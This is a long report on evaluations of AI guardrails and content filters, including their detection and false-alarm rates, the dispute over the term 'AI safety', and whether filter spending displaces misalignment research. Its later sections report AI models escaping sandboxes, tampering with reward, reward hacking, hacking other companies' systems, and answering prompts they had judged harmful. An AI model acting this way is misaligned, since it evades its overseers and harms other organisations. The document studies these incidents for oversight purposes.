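LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were designed to recognise known patterns of attack, not plainly worded requests, so the result is less damning for them than it looks. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it made the initial labels for the test data, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones. The BELLS score can also overstate how well a filter works. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.700 while missing almost every plain harmful request.

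In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it identified as harmful when separately asked to classify them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A firm could therefore improve its protection by adding an outside check, such as a second call to the same model to judge whether a prompt is harmful.

By 2026 the gap between filters and general models had closed for ordinary harmful content. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They work at Graz University of Technology, CeSIA and SPAR, a research training programme. They had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and state that none of them sells guardrails. The table shows some of their results for 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The last column estimates how many of the bank's 999,000 acceptable messages each system would wrongly flag,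 as a range based on the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate.

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms a month at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Filter | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0–13,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 1,000–19,000 |
| WildGuard | Filter | 92.5% | 0.3% | 1,000–19,000 |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Filter | 89.6% | 20.3% | 162,000–252,000 |
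| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1,000–19,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Filter | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0–13,000 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Filter | 74.1% | 2.3% | 11,000–47,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Filter | 70.4% | 2.0% | 9,000–43,000 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Filter | 52.9% | 1.7% | 7,000–38,000 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Filter | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0–13,000 |

The best filters matched the best general models and were typically about five times as fast. Most of the leading filters in 2025 were not in the earlier test, so this is not evidence that filters had improved. The Azure result is only a rough indication because it comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

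A perfect score on 300 harmless messages should not reassure the bank, because zero errors in 300 are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3% (last column), or 13,000 false alarms a month. By the same method, the bank would need about 3,800 harmless messages without a false alarm to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

Lakera did well at detection, but its lowest false positive rate in either study was 10.1%, about twenty times the advertised maximum. The task could explain part of the difference, since Check Point mainly advertises protection against prompt injection, data leaks and manipulation of the model. Waibl and colleagues also tested prompt injection, using two public collections. Lakera caught 99.5% of the attacks in the first and 91.6% in the second, which makes the claim about detection believable. Lakera also flagged 12.8% and 16.0% of the harmless texts, respectively.

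The 2026 study used Lakera's default policy, so a customer might do better with different settings. But a bank that kept the default and got the same results would have about 203,000 false alarms a month, and only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

People who deliberately try to evade a filter succeed at least some of the time against every system in these tests.

### Finance, reasoning and other languages

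General guardrail tests contain few of the questions that people ask a bank. Choi and colleagues built a test for finance, medicine and law, with 2,275 examples annotated by experts in those fields. Their classifier, ExpGuard, beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% at judging prompts and 15.3% at judging answers. They give ExpGuard away, so they had no product to sell, but the evaluation wasn't independent because they were testing their own classifier.

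ExpGuard may also have had an advantage in classifying answers. For both the training and test examples, the team used one language model to write answers that comply with a request and another to write refusals. A classifier trained on these texts could learn to recognise each model's style as well as the harm. ExpGuard probably handles financial content better than WildGuard, but a test with answers from the bank's own assistant would be better evidence.

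In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the Saudi oil company Aramco, compared 18 guardrail models and did not include one of their own. They wanted to know whether guardrails can judge the reasoning that many AI models write before their final answer. For example, a user asked a chatbot how to hide mace from airport security. The chatbot refused in its final answer, but its reasoning had already described ways to do it.

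The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100.

| Classifier | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91 | 93 | 83 | 84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 87 | 92 | 76 | 84 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 87 | 91 | 84 | 86 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 87 | 60 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69 | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59 | 64 | 59 | 58 |

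Most of the models were worse at judging reasoning than prompts or answers. This matters to the bank if its assistant shows customers the reasoning or stores it in a log that many employees can read. The models were also poor at identifying the words that made a text unsafe. The best, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, scored between 12 and 15 out of 100 on how well its quotations matched the right passages, so a reviewer at the bank should read the whole flagged message and not just the part the filter picks out.

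A newer version is not always better. Llama Guard 3 scored 73 on prompts in both languages combined, while Llama Guard 4 scored 67.

Llama Guard 4 was also the only one of the 18 filters that did worse on Chinese prompts than on English ones. But the other 17 are probably not better at filtering Chinese than English. The Chinese examples may have been easier, or a larger share of them may have been harmful, which tends to raise an F1 score even if the filter's error rates stay the same. The scores are useful for comparing filters in one language, but they are weak evidence of how one filter's performance differs between languages.

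Other multilingual tests cover more languages but have their own problems. According to Stepanov and Smechov, PolyGuard introduced a test with 29,000 examples and reported that its classifier beat other open ones by an average of 5.5% on multilingual tests. Stepanov and Smechov trained their own multilingual classifiers on machine translations into 23 languages. Translated examples are a poor guide to harms that exist in only one culture. A filter that recognises every English insult translated into Polish could still miss one that only Poles use.

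F1 scores on TRACE are no better a guide to performance on the bank's traffic than Llama Guard's original test results were, because 57% of the prompts in TRACE were unsafe. A classifier with 91% precision and recall on TRACE would wrongly flag about 12% of safe prompts. At that rate, the bank would get roughly 119,000 false alarms a month.

### Why the results disagree

The comparisons were fairly consistent about which open classifiers are good. Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and WildGuard did well at judging requests in both 2026 tests, while Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma did badly. Percentage scores varied much more between tests, as did results for commercial products.

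Much of Azure's poor result comes from differences between its categories and those in BELLS-O. On the BELLS-O categories closest to Azure's four, it caught between 74% and 93% of harmful requests, averaging 87%. It caught only 7% of requests about hacking and 13% of those about invading people's privacy, neither of which has a category in Azure's filter. A bank could reasonably use the filter to stop threats, but should not rely on it to catch requests for hacking help.

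A filter can score better on test data that resembles its training data. Stepanov and Smechov trained their Opir classifiers partly on the training portions of two public safety datasets and included one of those datasets in their evaluation. This is normal practice, and the test examples were new to the classifiers. But the training and test portions shared the same categories and labellers, so the classifiers could have learned the labellers' habits.

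The results from BELLS-O suggest that this kind of familiarity matters. All 24 systems tested on harmful requests did at least slightly better on published examples than on ones the researchers wrote themselves. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the published examples and 52% of the handwritten ones. Part of this gap may instead be because the researchers wrote no examples about harm to children, one of the easiest categories to detect.

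A test can even favour a model because a related model wrote some of the examples. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests, far ahead of the other systems. The researchers suspected bias because they had used another Mistral model to write some of the requests. When they had a different model rephrase those requests, the small model's result fell to 94%, and no other system's result changed much.

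The tester's choice of threshold can make an even bigger difference. Qwen3Guard came first in BELLS-O because Waibl and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have caught 82.3% of harmful requests and fallen to seventeenth of 24. The wording of the instruction also affects the accuracy of general models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 75% of the time with the short instruction used in the main test and 85% of the time with a longer one, while GPT-5.2 was more accurate with the short one.

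Testers also have to decide how to count requests for which a model gives no usable verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave none for about a fifth of the requests, and BELLS-O left these out when calculating the model's detection rate. If this happened with a customer's message, the bank would have to block the message, let it through or run the check again.

People also disagree about the right labels. Choi and colleagues classify as harmful a prompt that asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Lawyers are allowed to look for sympathetic jurors, and some would consider the prompt ordinary. In the 2025 CeSIA test, GPT-4 flagged only 30% of the requests for expert advice that were labeled harmful, and DeepSeek V3 flagged 3%. Either the models were bad at this category or many of the requests weren't very harmful.

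Labelling methods also vary. In TRACE, three language models voted on each label, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could accurately quote the text to support its verdict. Choi and colleagues required two of three models to agree on the category, which excluded even texts that all three considered harmful if each chose a different category. This rule removed 4.8% of the specialised examples they had generated, probably including many of the difficult ones, whereas a bank using a guardrail can't discard difficult messages.

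The toolkit company Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems, and Waibl and colleagues point out that its own products come top in most categories. The products may be the best, but the company also chose the tests, so it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether commercial interest influenced the results. The index covers off-topic answers and mentions of competitors, which the independent comparisons described here do not. A bank that wants to stop its assistant from recommending a competitor's mortgage therefore has almost no independent evidence to rely on.

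### What mathematics can prove about a classifier

Every result so far comes from a sample of texts, so it cannot rule out failures on other texts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove a stronger result. The classifiers they studied turn a text into a long list of numbers, multiply each number by a fixed weight, add up the products and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the total.

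The researchers collected these lists for thousands of toxic texts, treated each list as a point in space, and drew a box around the points. The lowest score in the box is always at a corner, so it is easy to find. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier provably flags everything in the box.

Here is an invented example with only two numbers, A and B. The classifier computes 2A − B + 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

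| Point | A | B | 2A − B + 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Toxic text 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Toxic text 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Worst corner of the box | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |

The classifier easily catches all three toxic texts, but the proof fails because the classifier would pass anything at the worst corner of the box, even though there may be no real text there. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the points more tightly, which would solve the problem in this small example. With many more dimensions, even a rotated box can contain a lot of empty space.

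The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxicity, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The proof failed for every box, although the classifiers had done well in ordinary tests. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because the researchers could not turn the failing points back into text, and the box for GPT-2 also contained many harmless texts, which a good classifier should pass.

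The researchers also tried a less strict method. They described the toxic points with bell curves instead of a box, and calculated how likely a point drawn from those curves was to score above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, certified coverage was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower, more cautious threshold, BERT reached 100%.

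A proof of this kind covers only the region that the researchers drew. The next toxic message may fall outside it, and the people who chose the examples may have had the wrong idea of toxicity. The proof also doesn't rule out false alarms, since a classifier that flagged every message would pass. The method requires access to the classifier's internal numbers, so the bank could not use it on a filter hosted by Microsoft or Lakera.

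### Who bears the false alarms

Published false positive rates probably understate over-blocking. BELLS-O used only clearly harmless requests, and Waibl and colleagues expect borderline ones to produce more false alarms. Researchers have built test sets, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, from safe requests that look unsafe. The bank could easily write its own test requests, such as "How do I kill a direct debit?", "What can a thief do with my card number?" or "My husband has died and I need to close his account".

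The filter would wrongly flag customers with such questions far more often than the average suggests. Suppose 10,000 of the bank's acceptable messages each month concern fraud, threats or a death, and the filter wrongly flags 20% of them but only 0.3% of the other 989,000.

| Acceptable messages | Number a month | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| About fraud, threats or a death | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
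| About anything else | 989,000 | 0.3% | 2,967 |
| All | 999,000 | 0.5% | 4,967 |

The filter would still meet Lakera's advertised rate. But a fraud victim who sent ten messages would have an 89% chance of being wrongly refused at least once, if errors were independent. People who write in a dialect the filter handles badly can face the same problem, as Perspective's results for African American English suggest.

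Mariaccia and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings a missed violation is worse than the inconvenience of an occasional false alarm. That is right for a request to build a weapon, but much less convincing for a bank's policy on tone or competitors. In the bank's case, a missed violation might be a slightly rude answer, while a false alarm might stop a customer from reporting a stolen card.

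The bank may still choose too strict a filter, because missed violations are easier to notice than wrongful refusals. A chatbot that swears gets into the newspapers, as DPD's did. A customer who is wrongly refused may phone the bank instead, or give up, and nobody connects this with the filter. The bank should regularly review a sample of blocked messages, including some from customers who left immediately afterwards.

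False-alarm rates also depend on how a false alarm is defined. Waibl and colleagues also tested harmless requests written in the style of typical attacks, and Lakera flagged 82% of them. They count these as false alarms because the requests are harmless. This might not matter to a bank, since very few customers ask about mortgages in that style, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose customers test software for security flaws.

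### Testing a filter before buying it

The published comparisons are good enough to produce a shortlist but not to choose a filter or a threshold, because the bank's customers, policy and share of violations differ from those in any public test. The bank should run two or three candidates on its own past messages, after removing personal data, without letting them block anyone.

Acceptable messages are easy to collect for the test, but violations are hard to find. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, an employee would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 200. The bank will probably have to add examples from complaints and from employees who try to break the policy. If a filter caught 196 of 200, its measured recall would be 98%, but the true figure for messages like these could be anywhere from about 95% to 99%.

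It should also calculate results separately for each language and for sensitive subjects such as fraud and bereavement, and use the same threshold and settings it plans to use with customers.

Recall and the false positive rate have to appear together, because a seller can improve either one at the expense of the other. Suppose the bank's test produced these results for two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
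|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Violations caught a month | 980 | 900 |
| False alarms a month | 4,995 | 500 |
| Precision | 16% | 64% |

Filter A catches 80 more violations a month and wrongly flags about 4,500 more messages, or 56 false alarms for each extra violation caught. That is worthwhile if the violations are leaks of customers' account numbers, but not if they are compliments about Northbank.

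## The dispute over calling content filters AI safety, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft calls its content filter Azure AI Content Safety. "AI safety" also usually means research on keeping AI systems under human control and preventing the worst case, in which they kill everyone. Since 2022, people in that field have complained that the shared name leads the public to think their work is about stopping chatbots from swearing.

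### How one word came to cover both

David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, traces the confusion to about 2015, when researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction began to call their subject "AI safety". Krueger, later a founding research director at the British government's AI institute, thinks they included ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, to make the subject respectable. This partly worked, but it also changed who used the name. The institute's other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a label that others had promoted because "AI safety" had become so broad.

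Social media companies already used "safety" in another sense, for the "trust and safety" teams that deal with pornography, racism and other content that breaks the platform's rules. When developers began to filter what chatbots wrote, "safety" was a natural name for the work in both content moderation and AI safety research, so much of the confusion was probably accidental.

Researchers coined "alignment" for a narrower problem. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes that problem as building an AI system that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. Developers then used the word for training chatbots to be helpful and polite, which made it ambiguous too.

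### Ridicule and backlash

A 2022 forum post called AI companies' blocks on offensive requests "safety theater". The writer thought the companies were mainly protecting themselves from liability while telling users that the blocks were for their own good. OpenAI, for example, had banned users from making photorealistic faces with its image generator DALL-E and presented the ban as a way to minimise risk. The writer argued that people who found such rules silly would also dismiss warnings about extinction from AI.

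The writer offered thin evidence for this, quoting a few tweets from a search for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". A critic replied that none of the tweets had reached 1,000 likes, and claimed to be able to find two on the other side for each one. The tweets show that some people mocked the term, but not that the field lost any support as a result.

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, feared more specifically that companies would present extremely inoffensive chatbots as alignment's great success, and that people annoyed by those chatbots might then oppose alignment itself. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. A developer that solved this problem could decide whether its system wrote sexual content or discussed politics, and customers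 could choose among developers. The same methods could therefore give annoyed users a less restrictive chatbot. Christiano put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at around 10–20%, so he thought it could be very bad if confusing alignment with inoffensiveness weakened efforts to prevent one.

Some readers were already confused. One commented under Christiano's post that alignment seemed to have turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics. Another described a backlash against Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose developer, Stability AI, had removed sexual images from the training data. The commenter knew of at least one person who had bought an expensive machine to adapt image models independently. This is only an anecdote, but buying hardware is stronger evidence of a backlash than a rude tweet would be.

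The Stability AI case also counts against the earlier forum post's advice to clean the training data instead of blocking requests, on the grounds that users would find this less oppressive. Stability AI cleaned the data, and many users were still angry.

### False confidence and internal credit

The forum post's writer also argued that a filter creates an illusion of safety, since the model behind it can still produce the blocked text. One reader doubted that this fools anybody, because people who use these models generally know that they can do harm. That is probably true of enthusiasts but less true of a company's directors. If the invented bank's head of technology told the board that its "AI safety system" catches 98% of violations, a director could easily conclude that the risks of AI are under control, even though the figure covers only messages that break the bank's policy.

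Jessica Dai made a related argument about training in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023). She criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to improve the chatbot. She argued that this method is "almost exactly tailored to build better products" because it rewards answers that sound good to the people comparing them. In her view, commercial incentives therefore often turn alignment work into disguised product development.

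To show what such training can leave in place, Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Neither used a slur, but both repeated a stereotype by naming the student Mei and making her shy, studious and diligent, with demanding parents. One prompt isn't enough to establish how common this is, and Dai accepted that the methods might still help with concrete harms. Her argument applies even more directly to guardrails, which leave the model unchanged, though their sellers do not usually claim to change it.

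Dai did not side with the people who worry about extinction. She thought talk of all-powerful AI was partly an advertisement for AI, and that it drew attention away from decisions about where to use algorithms at all. She and Christiano agree that inoffensive chatbots are a poor measure of progress on catastrophic risk, but they disagree about how seriously to take that risk.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong made a more personal accusation, alleging that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred brand safety and existential safety because this gained them influence within the company. If so, managers who cared about bad publicity would have rewarded staff for easy work on offensive answers, and the staff would have used the credit to support their concerns about extinction. The commenter named nobody and cited no documents, but offered to find links for some of the examples.

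A reply in the same thread gave what its writer called a "less sinister explanation". Researchers can't test a future catastrophe directly, so they study something similar in a small model and cite the catastrophe to explain why the work matters. Psychologists do much the same when they want to understand the mind but test twenty students. Researchers also make many of the decisions at AI companies, so this habit spreads from papers into the business.

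Another participant believed that mostly people other than the safety researchers did the detailed work on content restrictions, although safety teams had developed the training method. If so, the original allegation is less likely, but all three commenters were relying on impressions of companies that outsiders can't easily observe. The reply's explanation seems more plausible as a general account because it requires no coordinated dishonesty, but it would still leave managers with the same wrong idea of what the research had achieved.

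### Whether filters divert attention

These complaints are all based on the idea that people have limited attention for "AI safety". When a company launches a filter under that name, journalists, legislators and managers may count it as progress on the whole subject and ask fewer questions about misalignment.

Calling content filters "AI safety" can't matter much for most guardrail buyers, since a bank would never have studied misalignment, whatever Microsoft called its filter. Attention to misalignment matters more among model developers and regulators, who can carry out or require the research. A legislator who believed that "AI safety" meant blocking rude answers might reasonably see no need for a law about it.

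None of these writers measured whether the label diverts attention from the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers could test this by describing the same filter to two groups, as "AI safety" to one and as "content moderation" to the other, then asking both how worried they are about that risk. The label could also increase worry, since a chatbot that gets past its filter reminds people that developers do not fully control their models. Even if the label did divert attention, it would not necessarily divert money and staff.

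### What the safetywashing paper measured

The complaint about calling content filters AI safety is known as "safetywashing". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as improvements in safety. The paper tested whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. It did not study content filters, so its data do not test the complaint about them.

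The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the study's 26 chat models.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the results of each safety test. This measure compares rankings. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

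correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Rank for capability | Rank on safety test 1 | Rank on safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Correlation with capability | | 80% | −40% |

A company could improve its result on test 1 just by building a more capable model, while the least capable model ranks as the safest on test 2.

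The next table gives some of the results. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
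| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get around refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

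About half of the safety tests tracked general capability closely. Whether a test does so can depend on the measure it uses. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, also rewards accuracy. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a company could present the lower score as progress on safety. On one language test, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

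These results do not support the complaint about content filters, and in one respect they contradict it. Of the skills tested, resisting jailbreaks is the closest to what a guardrail does, and more capable models were not better at it. Work on jailbreak resistance is therefore not safetywashing in the paper's sense. The tests that looked worst were ones researchers associated with alignment and supervising very capable AI.

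The second finding also needs careful interpretation. Researchers use GPQA, a set of science questions, in experiments on supervision. A more capable model will naturally answer more of the questions correctly, but this doesn't show that a particular method of supervision adds nothing. MT-Bench measures whether people would like a chatbot's answers, which has little to do with whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a test good. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may have changed.

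Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why safetywashing happens. People assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their projects in terms that will attract grants. The first two could also apply to filters. But Ren and colleagues only propose these causes, and they can't tell from their correlations which one is responsible.

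### Arguments for the broad meaning

Stephen Casper answered Christiano in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* (Casper). He accepted that inoffensive chatbots could cause a backlash, but gave reasons to keep present-day problems and extinction in one field. The simplest is that present harms matter in themselves. If "safety" refers only to extinction, an algorithm that wrongly refuses someone a loan is apparently not a safety problem, even though it harms that person.

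This argument is convincing for some guardrails. A filter that stops an assistant from encouraging a suicidal customer is a safety device in the ordinary sense of the word. But the argument doesn't justify applying the term to the bank's rule about Northbank's mortgages, which protects the bank's sales. The same product can include both rules, so its name doesn't show whether a given filter is about safety.

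A second argument is that a developer who can't enforce a simple rule about content probably can't enforce a more important one. Christiano himself counts offensive answers as misalignment when the company that designed the system would prefer it not to give them. Some models failed in this way in the 2025 CeSIA test, answering prompts that they had classified as harmful.

Such failures are evidence of weak control, but success is much weaker evidence of strong control, because an outside filter may block every insult without making the model any less likely to produce them. Even training the model to refuse depends on people recognising bad answers. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the non-profit research institute MIRI, quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI that its techniques rely on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. Some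 content failures also result from vague rules. People disagree about what counts as rude, and their views change, whereas nearly everybody agrees on what it would mean for an AI to kill everyone.

Casper also expects that making present systems work well would produce techniques and laws that are useful for more dangerous ones. He thinks people who work on bias or self-driving cars should be natural allies of the extinction-focused community, but that it has driven some of them away by dismissing their work. He calls it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that this dismissiveness causes more backlash than inoffensive chatbots do. His evidence is a number of recent conversations, which is about as weak as the tweets in the forum post.

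A commenter under Casper's post pointed out that allying with one group can alienate potential allies in another, because many people who build AI see campaigners against bias as scolds and might listen more readily to someone who kept a distance from those campaigners.

Krueger's account suggests that both effects occurred. The broad label helped make the field respectable after 2015. Later, according to Krueger, the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias, which helped them do this. Krueger isn't sure how well the tactic worked. He doesn't think confusion over the term has seriously damaged the debate, and he is more worried about "alignment".

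### From "safety" to "security"

Krueger says the attacks led to some rebranding as "AI security". The institute where he worked, originally the AI Safety Institute, is now the AI Security Institute. The new name still covers both content filters and the danger of uncontrollable AI, since the institute funded BELLS-O, a comparison of filters for harmful content. Other official publications, such as the International AI Safety Report, continue to use "safety", and Krueger notes that the report covers more than existential risk.

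Guardrail vendors also talk more about security than they did in 2023, but this probably has more to do with security companies buying guardrail start-ups than with politics. The cloud providers use different terms in their product names: Microsoft has "Content Safety", Amazon has "Guardrails" and Google has "Model Armor".

"Security" usually implies protection from an enemy, while "safety" includes preventing accidents. Prompt injection fits the first description well because somebody has written the hidden instructions. The wrong answer Air Canada's chatbot gave about a bereavement discount doesn't fit, since nobody attacked the chatbot. Misalignment is harder to classify because the enemy, if that is the right word, would be the AI system itself, pursuing goals its owners did not choose, and that system is also what security is supposed to protect.

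The word "security" can therefore mislead buyers in the same way as "safety". For example, a bank might respond to the reports of Anthropic's models hacking other organisations by buying a filter for its customers' messages. The filter would protect the bank against a different danger, even though a salesperson could accurately call both dangers AI security problems.

More specific names would help. Peter Mattson's phrase for the MLCommons benchmark, "AI product safety", at least makes clear that the benchmark concerns products in ordinary use. In the bank's reports, "content filter" and "prompt-injection filter" would be clearer still, and "competitor filter" would show whom the rule about Northbank protects.

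## Whether guardrail spending displaces misalignment research

Without a market for guardrails such as content filters, more money or skilled people might have gone to misalignment research. This claim can in principle be tested, unlike most of the dispute over the word "safety".

### What would count as displacement

The net effect on research depends on three quantities:

net displacement = (guardrail spending × share that would otherwise have gone to research) − research that guardrail sales pay for

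The middle quantity matters most. The invented bank would pay $2,210 a month, or $26,520 a year, for all of Amazon's paid checks. Without them, it might buy another security product, hire someone part-time for its call centre or keep the money. It would almost certainly not fund misalignment research, so the share is zero, and the displacement is also zero however much the bank spends.

Suppose an AI developer has 20 engineers working on filters, and four of them (20%) would otherwise have studied misalignment. If sales of the filters pay for one extra misalignment researcher, the net displacement is three people.

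Nobody can directly observe what share of guardrail spending displaces misalignment research, because that depends on what would have happened without guardrails. The best available evidence is indirect: who controls the money, whether they would consider funding research, and what happened to research as guardrail spending grew. This evidence differs across three pools of money.

| Pool | Who decides | Could it have gone to misalignment research? | Evidence of movement |
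|---|---|---|---|
| Security and product budgets of firms that use AI | Heads of security, technology and products | Hardly ever | No documented case |
| AI developers' safety budgets | The developer's leaders | Yes | Anthropic moved staff to security in 2026, mostly from products |
| Philanthropic and public grants | Donors, foundation staff and officials | Yes, since this is often their purpose | Grants for AI safety grew quickly, though a little public money went to testing filters |

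### Firms that buy filters

Heads of security have more urgent uses for their money than misalignment research. Forrester described them as under budget pressure in 2025, so a bank that saved money on its filter would probably spend it on another security request it had turned down. A product team that saved money on a filter would spend it on the product.

The companies that bought guardrail start-ups had more to spend, but their alternatives were similar. Forrester compared the purchases with bigger cybersecurity deals of the same period, such as Wiz and CyberArk. If Palo Alto Networks had not bought Protect AI, it would most likely have bought another company or built the product itself.

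The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* allows a modest check on this. It lists the companies, governments and charities behind a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and none of the eight buyers in Forrester's list is among them. The buyers may have supported such research elsewhere, but there is no sign that they paid for their acquisitions by giving up an existing commitment to it.

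Two large guardrail sellers, Microsoft and AWS, are on the list. Neither company's share is public, and it may be small compared with what the company spends on filters. Their support shows that a company can sell filters and still fund alignment research, though either company might give more if it had no filter business.

### AI developers' safety budgets

Displacement is most plausible inside the companies that build the models, because the same managers fund both filters and misalignment research, and some employees could work on either.

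Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's preparations into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Security prevents theft or sabotage of its models, safeguards prevent people from using them dangerously, and alignment work is meant to ensure that the models do not cause harm on their own initiative. Filters belong mainly to safeguards and misalignment research to alignment, so a developer could report a growing "safety" budget while the alignment part shrank. Outsiders don't have the figures for each area that would reveal this.

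Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the clearest public example of a developer moving staff. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer. It was not a response to the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests, which the company disclosed a month before it published the piece on 31 August.

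The engineers came from product teams, which paused most new feature development. Researchers moved to safeguards and security from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks). The effort therefore seems to have mainly displaced work on more capable models and new features. But Anthropic said the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary, so some misalignment research may have paused too.

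This is weak evidence against displacement, since it covers a few months at one company and comes from that company. It also has little bearing on content filters, because most of the measures Anthropic lists concern its own computers, such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters and reducing the number of accounts with access to the models.

Anthropic increased its work on misalignment during the same spring. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Security and alignment work both seem to have grown by taking resources from products. If they had been competing for a fixed budget, one should have shrunk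 when the other grew.

Anthropic's later experiment shows what misalignment research adds. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat or already had. In simulated tests, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the same cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models behaved as badly.

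The experiment supports an explanation of why a model misbehaves and a remedy, which is to repair the training environments. A filter could at most have blocked some of the model's actions, so a developer that bought better filters and cut this research would lose both the explanation and the remedy.

### A failure outside the filter's view

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability and carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can break into another company's computers without writing any of the text a content filter is built to catch, such as threats or investment advice. The bank's filter also runs only after the bank deploys a finished model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, points out that this incident arose much earlier in development.

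Other kinds of guardrail are more relevant. After the incidents involving its own models, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has the same design as the monitors that security companies sell for agents, but is applied to a model still under test.

Anthropic's released models also have classifiers that block the writing of malicious software, but the company had switched these safeguards off in the tests that went wrong, to measure what the models could do. The classifiers might have stopped some of the harmful actions, but they would not have made the models less likely to attempt them.

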